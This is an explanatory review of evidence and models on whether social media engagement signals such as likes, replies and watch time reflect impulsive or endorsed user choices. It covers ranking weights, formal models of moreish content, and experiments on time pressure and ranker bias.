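# Evidence on whether platform engagement signals reflect impulsive or endorsed choices

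## What engagement signals are and what is claimed about them

Social media platforms hold more posts than anyone could read, so they rank them, mostly by predicting how each user will respond. The predictions rest on engagement signals, which are recorded behaviours that a platform uses to infer interest, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or the time a video stays on screen. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that these signals drive feeds more than any explicit set of values does. Critics object that the signals largely reflect impulse, and that people would choose a different feed if they stopped to think.

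Platforms want users who are content, who return and who see advertisements, but these goals don't determine which post to show first at a given moment. Platforms therefore rely on reactions such as taps and pauses, which they can collect for nearly every post. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, defines engagement in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, and treats it as a proxy for the larger goals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which grew out of a workshop of industry and academic experts, reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement serves one of those goals by raising retention, or how often users return on later days.

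### How the ranking works

*How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (2021), by three Facebook managers, Lada, Wang and Yan, describes how Facebook ranks posts. Friends, groups and followed pages supply more than a thousand candidate posts for one user, and a lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely the user is to like each remaining post, comment on it and so on. The system combines these predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. A final pass breaks up runs of similar posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, still gives the figure of 500. The predictions it lists include how likely the user is to scroll past a post, to skip a video, or to follow a link and stay on the other site.

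The combining step is a weighted sum. For user *u* and post *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁ · *P*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂ · *P*₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₙ · *P*ₙ(*u*, *i*)

Each *P* is the predicted probability that a user who sees the post will perform one behaviour, such as liking it, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that behaviour. Models learn the probabilities from past behaviour, and the company chooses the weights. Engagement-based ranking means ordering posts by a sum of this kind.

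Suppose a user could see two posts, a friend's photo of a dog and a columnist's jibe at cyclists, and the ranker counts three behaviours, including likes, with a weight of 1, and shares, with a weight of 2. The probabilities in this example are invented and higher than real engagement rates tend to be. Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the engagement rate below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

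| | Dog photo | Jibe at cyclists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a share | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Score if a reply has weight 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Score if a reply has weight 10 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

The dog post ranks above the other post when the reply weight is 1, ties with it at 3, and ranks below it at 10. The user and the predictions are the same in all three cases.

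Real weights have varied a great deal. Facebook's 2018 formula, called "meaningful social interactions", gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. The company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight on comments high, according to the internal documents Narayanan drew on. Twitter, now X, published its formula in 2023. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) counts ten predicted behaviours in it. In the list Social Media Today printed, a like had weight 0.5, a retweet (passing a post on to one's own followers) 1 and a reply 13.5. An earlier version made a reply worth 27 retweets, as New York University's CSMaP noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* Even with a reply weight of 13.5, the jibe in the example would score more than three times as high as the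 dog.

X released new working weights on 13 August 2026, according to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code by the developer JOPR, counts about sixty predictions. A like still has a weight of 0.5, a reply has 5 and copying a link has 20, while predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower the score. The weights have kept changing, and *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December thread by Mick, another reader of the code, puts a like at 0.708.

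These weights multiply predicted probabilities, and as JOPR points out, a rare action needs a large weight to influence the score at all, so the weights don't show how much X values each action. They do affect what users see. In an August 2026 statement printed in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger) in users' feeds, because angry replies led the system to show people more of what angered them. He said that X gave the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. On JOPR's reading, the boost in the published code is smaller. It adds 15 to the base reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large.

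The behaviours in such a sum also differ in how much thought they take. Typing a reply takes some effort, a like takes a tap, and viewing time accumulates while the user does nothing. Platforms tend to favour low-effort signals because they yield far more data. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Narayanan was glad that Twitter's formula appeared to leave out dwelling, the pause over a post while scrolling. The August 2026 code does count dwelling, at 0.004 per predicted second, so about two minutes of predicted viewing add as much to a score as a like predicted with certainty.

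### Where the worry came from

Recommender systems originally relied on ratings rather than behaviour. Netflix, for example, tried to predict the ratings users would give films on a five-star scale, and in 2006 it offered a million-dollar prize for more accurate predictions. Behaviour then displaced ratings across the industry because it was plentiful and predicted future behaviour well. Platforms soon learned that a particular behavioural signal could mislead them. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, but found its pages full of clickbait thumbnails and switched to expected watch time, which is also a measure of behaviour.

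Recommender-system researchers Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) gave an early statement of the deeper objection in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*. They used "behaviorism" to mean their field's habits of preferring implicit feedback to explicit ratings, judging a system by A/B tests of user activity (comparisons between randomly chosen groups of users) and ignoring what people say when it conflicts with what they do. Their best example came from Neil Hunt's 2014 conference talk about Netflix. The company's key measure was whether users watched films, which doesn't distinguish someone who gets value from the service from someone who is addicted to it.

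The paper makes an argument and presents no new data. It concedes a good deal to the other side, including a practitioner's remark that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". Its most useful contribution is to distinguish two explanations for why people say one thing and do another, which look the same in a log of clicks. Ekstrand and Willemsen argue that people may misunderstand their own desires, in which case a recommender should follow the behaviour. Or people may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on past actions will reinforce what they want to stop.

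### Preferences, endorsement and welfare

A nurse might come home from a late shift, open a video app to find a recipe, and spend forty minutes watching strangers argue in car parks. Afterwards she wishes she had skipped those clips.

If a user watches clips of car-park arguments to the end, an observer can infer from her behaviour that she prefers them, and this is her revealed preference. If a survey under one of the clips asks whether she wants more like it and she says no, that is her stated preference. An endorsed choice is one she would approve of on reflection. Surveys measure endorsement only indirectly, because she may answer carelessly or give the answer she thinks a sensible person would give. The time limits she sets herself and the payment she would want for giving up the app are also indirect evidence.

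Automatic behaviour is fast action with little deliberation, such as when a user keeps watching as one clip ends and another begins. Psychologists often call it System 1, in contrast to deliberate System 2 choice. People don't always regret automatic behaviour. Someone might laugh at a friend's video without thinking and be glad of it the next day. "Impulsive" here describes only automatic behaviour that the person does not endorse.

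Welfare is how well off she is, and it can differ from all of these. The clips may have helped her unwind, and her regret may be mostly guilt. Watching the documentary she would have endorsed might have made her lose an hour's sleep.

Economists and computer scientists have long relied on revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and the host cannot tell which from consumption alone. Refilling a bowl of salad would be harmless. In the paper's formal model, a platform that tries to please its users can still make them worse off. The model treats the preferences of the reflective self as the person's real ones,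 a contestable assumption, since reflection can also be wrong about what is good for a person.

### Four claims

The criticism of engagement-based ranking usually arrives as a single thesis, but it contains four claims, and they need different evidence.

1. Engagement and stated preference diverge: people click on, watch and reply to things that they say they do not want.
2. They diverge because engagement is automatic.
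3. Rankers trained on engagement amplify the automatic part.
4. Users would be better off if feeds followed what they endorse.

What people engage with may not always conflict with what they say they want. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham, a former platform data scientist, reports that companies have often asked users directly about nudity, bad language and partisan posts, and have been disappointed to find the answers fairly positive. For such material, the conflict may instead be between users and everyone else.

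Where there is a gap, its cause remains open. Someone who reads the jibe at cyclists, thinks for ten minutes and writes a careful rebuttal has engaged deliberately, but she may truthfully say that she would rather not see such posts. In that case, claim 1 holds but claim 2 fails. A recent study of 715 X users gives this possibility some support. In Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the clearest mismatch between people's values and the posts they engaged with appeared in their replies, according to Epstein's comments to 404 Media. Replying is among the more effortful signals. If automatic behaviour were the whole explanation, we would expect the mismatch to be worst for effortless signals such as viewing time. Angry replies can also be impulsive, though. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says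 in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) only that people sometimes engage because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, which doesn't settle how much thought went into a reply.

Claim 2 can be true without claim 3. If absent-minded tapping added 0.05 to the probability of a like on every post, the scoring formula would raise every score by the same amount and the order of the feed would not change. The ranking favours impulsive engagement only if some posts attract more of it than others, the models detect the difference, and the weights do not cancel it.

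Amplification means showing a kind of content more often than a named alternative feed would, usually the reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first from accounts the user follows. Without a baseline, a feed full of angry posts may only reflect whom the user chose to follow. Milli and colleagues cite the theory that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extremist channels. Later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. Milli and colleagues add that even a proper baseline leaves some doubt, because a user may prefer the more emotional posts from followed accounts and have no button for saying so. Researchers usually collect this evidence through an audit, a study that records what a live algorithm shows real users but doesn't require access to its code. They often express the results in standard deviations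 (SD), a unit for comparing effect sizes in which 0.2 is usually called small.

The largest inferential gap is between claim 3 and claim 4. Even if a ranker pushes car-park arguments at the nurse, a feed built on her survey answers might leave her no better off. She could find it dull and open another app, her answers could be a poor guide to what does her good, or the change could be too small to matter. Changing the ranking can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* finds that such changes seldom have large effects on user satisfaction or well-being.

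However, claim 4 does not depend on claim 2. The cyclist who is tired of writing rebuttals might well be happier with fewer jibes in her feed, even if she thought carefully about each reply. So evidence against the automatic explanation would weaken critics' psychological account, but it would not show that engagement-based feeds serve people well.

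## Models in which engagement rises while users lose

An item in a feed benefits a user only if it is worth more to her than what she would otherwise be doing. Suppose the time it takes to view one item would be worth 0.6 to her elsewhere. If she views ten items worth 1 each, she gains 10, gives up 6 and comes out 4 ahead. If the platform then changes her feed and she views thirty items worth 0.5 on average, she gains 15, gives up 18 and comes out 3 behind. Engagement has tripled, so a platform that counts only items viewed would record the change as a success.

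Kleinberg and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the party guest and the potato chips, offer a formal model to explain why anyone would stay for thirty items, which the arithmetic alone doesn't explain.

### Two systems in one session

The model splits the user into system 1, which reacts only to the current item, and system 2, which cares about the whole visit. Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

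- **Value** (*v̄*) is the average worth to system 2 of an item the user still wants.
- **Span** (*q*) is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- **Moreishness** (*p*) is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. The word is British slang for food that is hard to stop eating.
- **The outside option** (*W*) is what the time taken by one item would be worth elsewhere.

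System 2 decides whether to open the app. After that, if an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 takes over, and she stays if she still wants more and leaves if she is done. If she is done but the items keep appealing to system 1, she can't leave until one doesn't. Until then, she gets nothing from the items and loses *W* on each one.

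A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and an overrun, which lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Adding them up gives

average items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The ten-item visit corresponds to *v̄* = 1, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0. One way to get the thirty-item visit is to raise *v̄* to 1.5 and *p* to about 0.95. She then views ten items worth 1.5 each and twenty worth nothing, which average 0.5. The ten items she wanted are better than before and give her a net gain of 9, but she loses 12 on the overrun.

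In the model, though, this user wouldn't open the app, because system 2 knows how visits tend to go and decides against them if it expects a loss. A single session can still leave her worse off than not visiting, but the average visit can't, so the most a platform can do is reduce her average gain to zero. An average loss of 3 could persist only if she misjudged her visits or arrived without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues mention one way she might arrive without deciding, which is that a friend shares a video through another app and she starts watching before system 2 has made a choice.

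The table keeps *v̄* at 1, *q* at 0.9 and *W* at 0.6, and raises only moreishness.

| Moreishness | Average items viewed | Average net value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 0.85 | 15.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Sessions lengthen until moreishness reaches about 0.87, and then the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero net value. They compare the sudden exit to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users.

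The cliff arises partly because the model assumes that boredom sets in all at once. In an alternative version, each item is worth a little less than the one before. The user responds to rising moreishness by planning to leave earlier, so session length climbs in stretches broken by small drops.

### When longer sessions are good news

Longer sessions can also mean users are better off. If moreishness is zero and the platform finds content with higher value and longer span, engagement and net value rise together, and maximising one also maximises the other.

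A mixed case is probably more realistic, because people often enjoy what hooks them. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that *v̄* = 1 + 0.5*p*, with span and the outside option as before. The user does best when moreishness is about 0.65. She then views about 12 items and gains 6.1, compared with 4 from content with no moreishness. A platform that maximises engagement would raise moreishness to about 0.94, where she views 24 items and gains nothing. Banning moreishness, however, would reduce her best possible gain by about a third.

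Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish, or longer in span and lower in value per item, or both. The second case requires no impulse. Someone fixing a tap may need one good video but get a series of twenty, each with a bit of the answer. If moreishness is zero and the outside option is worth 0.6 per item, ten items worth 1 each yield a net 4, while twenty worth 0.7 each yield 2. Engagement doubles and the user's gain halves, even though she chose every item deliberately. So even in the model that critics of impulsive engagement rely on most, engagement can mislead without any automatic behaviour.

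The paper also shows that engagement is a safe target when no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same per item. If moreishness never exceeds 0.05 and every kind of content has a value within 0.01 of 1, then a user whose ideal session is ten items loses at most about 0.25 when the platform maximises engagement. These conditions are hard to meet for a feed that mixes news, friends' photos and strangers' arguments, although a narrow service might come close.

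The model also covers pages that offer a choice of what to watch next. More thumbnails give system 2 better options, but they also raise the chance that one appeals to system 1. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten does is 65%. A platform that picks the number of thumbnails by testing engagement will tend to show too many, though Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where it shows too few.

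### Two users with the same record

A platform can't tell these situations apart from session length. Suppose a wanted item is worth 2 to each of two users, Ana and Ben, and the outside option is worth 0.6.

| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Span | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Moreishness | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Items wanted, on average | 10 | 5 |
| Overrun, on average | 4 | 9 |
| Items viewed, on average | 14 | 14 |
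| Average net value | 11.6 | 1.6 |

Ana is mostly satisfied and Ben is mostly captured, but their session lengths have the same distribution. In the model, a session's length is the sum of two independent random durations, one governed by span and the other by moreishness. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the distribution of the sum, so a session of any given length is equally likely for both users. Recording more session lengths therefore wouldn't help tell them apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different underlying causes produce the same data.

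Real platforms record much more than session length, and some of it may be informative. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra data.

A platform could ask users to rate their satisfaction at the end of each session and compare the ratings with session length. Ana's ratings would rise with length throughout. Ben's would rise up to about eleven items and then fall, because most of the extra length beyond that point is overrun.

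Users could report how much they had meant to view. Ben, for example, would report that he meant to view five items, when he actually viewed fourteen. Comparing intended with actual viewing helps to estimate moreishness, but minimizing regretted use would be a poor target, since a user who never visits has no regretted use.

A prompt to take a break gives system 2 a chance to decide whether to continue. Ana would usually keep watching after the prompt, while Ben would be more likely to leave. Autoplay reduces that chance, so if turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

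If visitors stay longer but fewer people visit, the likely cause is moreishness, which drives away people with better uses for their time.

Each of these methods needs an assumption from outside the data. Survey answers have to reflect what system 2 values, and a break prompt has to interrupt system 1 rather than simply annoy people. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that design changes also need such an assumption, since a platform can't learn anything from how users respond to autoplay unless someone already has an idea of what autoplay does to them.

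### Return visits

A visit lengthened by impulse may look like a satisfying one, but people might be less keen to repeat it. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, therefore propose inferring what users value from when they come back, rather than from likes or watch time.

Their model is a Hawkes process, a statistical tool often used for earthquakes, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Here the events are visits. A user's visit rate at any moment is

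visit rate = μ + Σ [*a*₁β₁e^(−β₁*s*) + *a*₂β₂e^(−β₂*s*)]

where μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, the sum runs over her past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. The quantity *a*₁ is larger when a session's content suited her impulsive tastes, and *a*₂ is larger when it gave her something she values. The two β terms set how quickly each effect fades.

The method depends on the pull of moreish content fading faster (at rate β₁) than the pull of useful content (at rate β₂). In most of the simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so one unit of time after a session, less than 2% of the pull of moreish content remains, compared with 37% for useful content. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the two rates differ and some technical conditions hold, a platform with enough visit data can separate a user's taste for useful content from their taste for moreish content, and rank by the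 former. If the rates are equal, the separation fails, and in their simulations the estimates of a user's tastes became very inaccurate.

They tested the method only on synthetic data generated by the same model. It reached the highest utility possible in that setup, while ranking by a blend of the two tastes, their stand-in for engagement, lost almost half of that utility when the tastes were even slightly opposed. This shows that the estimation works if people behave as the equations describe. The method also needs a lot of data. The simulation that varied the fading rates used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single user, which someone opening an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce. Pooling similar users, as the paper suggests, would reduce the data needed from each. The proof also requires that the content of a session not depend on when the user visited before,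 whereas real feeds are updated using data from every visit.

The more basic objection is that people may keep returning out of habit. The paper treats continued return visits as more likely to be conscious decisions, and allows for impulsive returns only if their cause fades quickly. But the nurse who opens a video app after every late shift may do it for years without deciding to. Her visits would look like the slow, durable pattern that Agarwal and colleagues interpret as utility. They say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, and concede that users may keep returning while their goals go unmet. They still expect return visits to be a better guide to utility than engagement is when averaged across many users, and cite evidence that utility and retention are correlated.

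The assumption that users return deliberately is plausible, but a lot depends on it. Platforms often track retention in their own tests. The higher retention under engagement-based ranking supports that ranking if users return deliberately, but it is what a critic would predict if they return out of habit. Habit also undermines the floor on user welfare in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because a user who opens the app automatically can lose on the average visit and still return the next day.

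### Ratings, and what the user would do instead

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) compares users' choices with their ratings to help separate two motives for choosing an item. These are enrichment, meaning the item's lasting value to the user, and temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. Both influence what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but the model gives enrichment more weight in ratings, on the grounds that rating something takes more reflection. The paper acknowledges that the model suits film and video sites better than social feeds, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

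Anwar and colleagues' most useful addition is to account for what else a user could be doing. One of the three authors once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where it had less competition. They prove that, if a platform knows enough about its users, it should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user ignores it and does something else.

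Suppose a lecture has enrichment 8 and a 20% chance of being watched, and a lively science programme has enrichment 5 and an 80% chance. If the user would otherwise be gambling online, with enrichment 2, the programme is the better recommendation, with expected enrichment of 4.4 against 3.2 for the lecture. If she would otherwise be revising for an exam, with enrichment 6, the lecture is better, by 6.4 to 5.2, mainly because she will probably ignore it and revise.

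In simulations where the platform's items were more enriching on average than the alternatives, ranking by predicted clicks or by temptation alone left users better off than ranking by ratings, because both kept users away from the less enriching alternatives. When the alternatives were more enriching, tempting recommendations drew users away from them. Whether engagement-based ranking harms a user therefore depends partly on what the user would do without it, which the platform rarely observes.

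Anwar and colleagues also tested their method using MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. The dataset doesn't record which films users were offered and passed over, so they simulated those choices. They assumed that temptation had no influence on the ratings. Their method did better than ranking by clicks or ratings, but they had built the simulation on their own model.

The models show that engagement can rise while users lose, but none of these papers measures moreishness or temptation in a live social feed. The models also make predictions that could fail, such as Ben's ratings falling after the eleventh item, or break prompts emptying some feeds much faster than others. The theory alone can't determine the size of the loss. In the table of rising moreishness, the user loses 0.6 of her original 4 if the true figure is 0.5, and 3.4 if it is 0.85, and the theory gives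 no reason to prefer either figure. Finding the true figure requires data. Agan and colleagues, for example, paired a model of biased clicks with experiments.

### Steering the ranker by holding back

The models so far treat the user as passive once she is inside the app, but people can also try to train their feeds. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this succeeds against an algorithm that maximises engagement. In the model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and system 1 determines how long the engagement lasts.

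One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when she accepts a recommendation, autoplay keeps her listening for an average of ten tracks of the singer or four of calm music. The calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8. If she always accepts, the platform gets more listening from the singer and has no reason to offer anything else. To change that, she has to accept the singer less than 40% of the time, so that the average per recommendation falls below four tracks, and each time she refuses she gives up the 8 she would have enjoyed.

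Other users affect how hard this is. The platform starts out unsure what kind of listener she is, and if enough people who look like her do want the singer, it will open with the singer whatever she does. She then has to choose between refusing until the platform learns and giving in. Refusing once costs her 8 and improves each later recommendation by 2, so she needs four better recommendations to break even. In Shirali's terms, her horizon must exceed

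value of preferred item / (value of preferred item − value of tempting item)

which is 10/2, or five recommendations including the one she refuses. If the singer were worth 9, it would be ten. Steering is therefore most burdensome when the tempting content is nearly as good as what she wants, although she also has less to gain then. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts everything and ends up with the feed that suits the platform.

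A button for signaling disinterest can help. If pressing it lowers the listener's payoff by 0.2, the required horizon in this example falls from 5 to 3.5. Pressing it shows the platform what kind of listener she is, so she can still play the singer now and then without misleading the platform. The signal works partly because of this lower payoff, which listeners who want the singer have no reason to accept.

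Shirali's result is a theorem and uses no user data. It assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the platform knows users' strategies, and that system 2 makes a decision before every engagement. The last assumption fits a music listener choosing a playlist, but it may not fit the users critics worry about most, such as someone watching clips that start automatically.

Experimental evidence suggests that users try to steer their recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a music player built for the study. They told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and gave randomly chosen groups different descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Participants who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as those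 who heard that it mainly used listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half described changing their behaviour to influence recommendations on their own platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it.

The experiment shows that people try to steer their recommendations, but it can't show whether they succeed, because the songs didn't respond to what participants did. It still complicates the view that engagement is impulsive, since some likes are deliberate attempts to influence the ranker and some skipped songs are ones the listener would have enjoyed. Cen and colleagues point out that a platform's data therefore depend partly on what users believe about its algorithm, so behaviour recorded under one ranking system may be a poor guide to how the same people would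 behave under another.

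## Algorithms trained on rushed and on unhurried choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested experimentally whether haste changes what people choose and whether a ranker trained on hasty choices passes the change on. Theirs is the most direct test of claims 2 and 3. They studied favouritism towards one's own group, such as people of the same race, because psychologists have found that snap judgements tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. In the laboratory they controlled how rushed people felt. They then audited Facebook, where they could only observe.

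The paper treats slow choices as the better guide to what people want, but acknowledges that nobody can know a person's "true" preferences for certain. Psychologists also disagree about how cleanly choices divide into fast and slow.

### A click model with a bias term

In Agan and colleagues' model, a user works down a list and decides whether to click on each post. The probability depends on what the post is worth to her (*u*) and on who wrote it:

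probability of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*(1 − *b* · *g*)))

Here *g* is 0 for a post from her own group and 1 for a post from anyone else (the out-group). The bias is *b*, and the central assumption is that *b* is larger when she chooses fast. Suppose that *u* is 2, and that *b* is 0.1 when she takes her time and 0.4 when she hurries. She clicks on a post from her own group 88% of the time. She clicks on an out-group post 86% of the time when unhurried and 77% when rushed. The post is worth the same to her in every case, but a platform that infers preferences from clicks would infer that its value to her differs.

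The formula works as intended only when *u* is positive, meaning she is more likely than not to click. For a post she would probably skip, the bias term pushes the click probability up towards a half, so out-group posts would get more clicks. Real engagement rates are far below a half. Subtracting a penalty from *u* would avoid the problem, and the argument that follows doesn't depend on the exact formula.

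A ranker trained on biased clicks can be more biased than the clicks themselves. It predicts from a post's recorded features, so it has to treat posts with the same features alike. If users avoid some out-group posts, it also predicts fewer clicks on other out-group posts that resemble them. Platforms also pool data across users, so a person with no bias can get a feed that reflects other people's bias.

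Prediction also removes noise, so sorting a feed by predicted click rates turns a slight tendency in behaviour into a fairly regular ordering. In one example, own-group posts have a click rate 1 percentage point higher on average. Click rates also vary from post to post, with a standard deviation of 1 point from factors in the ranker's data and 5 points from factors outside it. (Agan and colleagues use these values in a simulation.) If one post is drawn at random from each group, the own-group post will have the higher actual click rate about 56% of the time. It will have the higher *predicted* click rate about 76% of the time, because the predictions leave out the larger source of variation.

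This would happen with any small regularity, including a preference that users had thought about carefully. Haste matters in the model only because it makes the initial bias larger.

### Choosing films against the clock

For the first experiment, Agan and colleagues recruited 981 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and asked each to choose four films from a list of 42. The page showed three films at a time, each with a recommender's name, such as "Amanda A.", and participants could load more films or open the full review. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned the recommenders' names, which signaled race and gender. Different people therefore saw the same film with different recommenders, so the films themselves can't explain any average preference for own-group names.

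The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of two time limits. The rushed group had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The unhurried group had 15 minutes, an assurance that this was plenty, and a slower clock.

A recommender counted as own-group if the name matched the participant's race or gender. For a white man, this broad definition includes Black men and white women, and leaves only women of colour in the out-group. The second experiment repeated the design with 753 white men to make the groups easier to define.

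For each experiment, the researchers then trained one ranker on rushed choices and another on unhurried choices, using 70% of the participants in each condition. Both rankers were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers compared them on the remaining 30% of participants from both conditions, so both ordered films for the same people.

The table gives the own-group advantage from the paper's regressions, with standard errors in brackets for the differences. Researchers usually treat an estimate as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

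| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices, unhurried (percentage points) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Choices, rushed | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 2.1 (1.0) | −0.3 (1.2) |
| Ranker trained on unhurried choices (slots) | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Ranker trained on rushed choices | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Difference | 1.7 (0.5) | 1.4 (0.6) |

In the first experiment, rushed participants favoured own-group names more than unhurried participants did, and a direct test of this difference just reached statistical significance. In the second experiment, neither group showed a detectable preference, and the difference between them was slightly in the opposite direction.

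Some figures in the paper's text don't match its regressions. In the text, the own-group advantage in experiment 1 is 3.1 points for rushed participants and 1.4 for unhurried ones. If those figures are right, the gap is 1.7 points, which might not pass the threshold. For experiment 2, the 0.5-point advantage among rushed participants is reported as a 12% increase, but participants chose about 13% of the out-group films they saw, so the increase is about 4%.

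Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an extra own-group advantage of about 1.1 points under time pressure, with a standard error of 0.8, which is weak evidence for an effect of haste. The two samples differed, so the effect may exist in a mixed population but not among white men, though the paper gives no reason to expect this.

The time pressure may also have been too mild. In experiment 1, the rushed group took 3.8 minutes on average, and the unhurried group took 5.7 of the 15 minutes it was allowed. Both groups looked at about 26 films, so the rushed participants spent roughly 9 seconds per film and the others 13. People scrolling through a feed often decide much faster than either group. The laboratory study therefore compared two fairly slow kinds of choice, one of them more stressful, and a null result doesn't rule out a larger bias in a real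 feed.

The experiments measure very little about welfare. Because the names were random, participants who favoured own-group names got films that were, on average, about as good as anyone else's. Most of the harm was to the recommenders whose suggestions people passed over. Agan and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with their choices, but don't report whether rushed participants were less satisfied.

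### What the rankers picked up

The rankers' results were more consistent than the people's. In both experiments, the ranker trained on rushed choices favoured own-group names by about one and a half slots more than the one trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues regard experiment 2 as evidence for their argument about noise, because the bias was too small to detect in individual choices but became visible once the ranker averaged them.

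In experiment 2, the ranker trained on rushed choices was more biased than the one trained on unhurried choices, even though the unhurried participants showed a slightly larger preference. This is hard to explain if the ranker simply enlarged the pattern in the choices. The estimate of the preference under time pressure has a wide margin of error, so the true preference may have been larger. But a random forest can also pick up accidental patterns in its training data and apply them consistently to new people. The paper describes one forest per condition, and a standard error calculated from held-out participants doesn't account for chance differences in who was in the training sample. Training many forests on resampled participants would show how often a gap of this size appears by chance.

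The rankers also had only ten inputs, and two of them were the recommender's apparent race and gender. Most of the others described the participant, and the only facts about the film were its IMDb rating and whether it belonged to the participant's favourite genre. With so few inputs, names could easily have a large influence. A commercial ranker has far more information about each post. It may not have race as an input, but Agan and colleagues point out that other data can often stand in for it.

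In a third experiment, the researchers tested the ranker trained on experiment 2's rushed choices. They recruited 757 white men, rushed all of them, and showed half of them a random list and the other half a list sorted by the ranker. The ranker placed own-group names about 8 slots higher, roughly as large an effect as a film being in the participant's favourite genre. The own-group advantage in participants' choices was about 1 percentage point with the random list and about 4 with the sorted list. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty" because the ranker makes out-group recommendations harder to find, and users are then less likely to choose the ones they see.

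The sorted list came with a statement that its order reflected what the researchers thought the participant would like most, so some people may have followed that advice rather than just the order. The experiment is good evidence that a biased ranking changes what people choose, which could affect the next round of training data. But because nobody saw a list from a ranker trained on unhurried choices, it doesn't show that slower training choices would have reduced the damage.

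### A second attempt

The researchers planned a larger test in 2025. Agan (2025), a registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, describes an experiment in which 1,600 white men on Prolific would each choose five films, half of the men with a five-minute limit. Fieldwork was due to run from 14 to 18 July. The researchers changed the plan on 18 July, according to the change log of the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists record their plans for experiments. They added a second experiment with another 1,600 men and a one-minute limit, explaining that they "do not know how fast people need to go" to feel stressed or act automatically.

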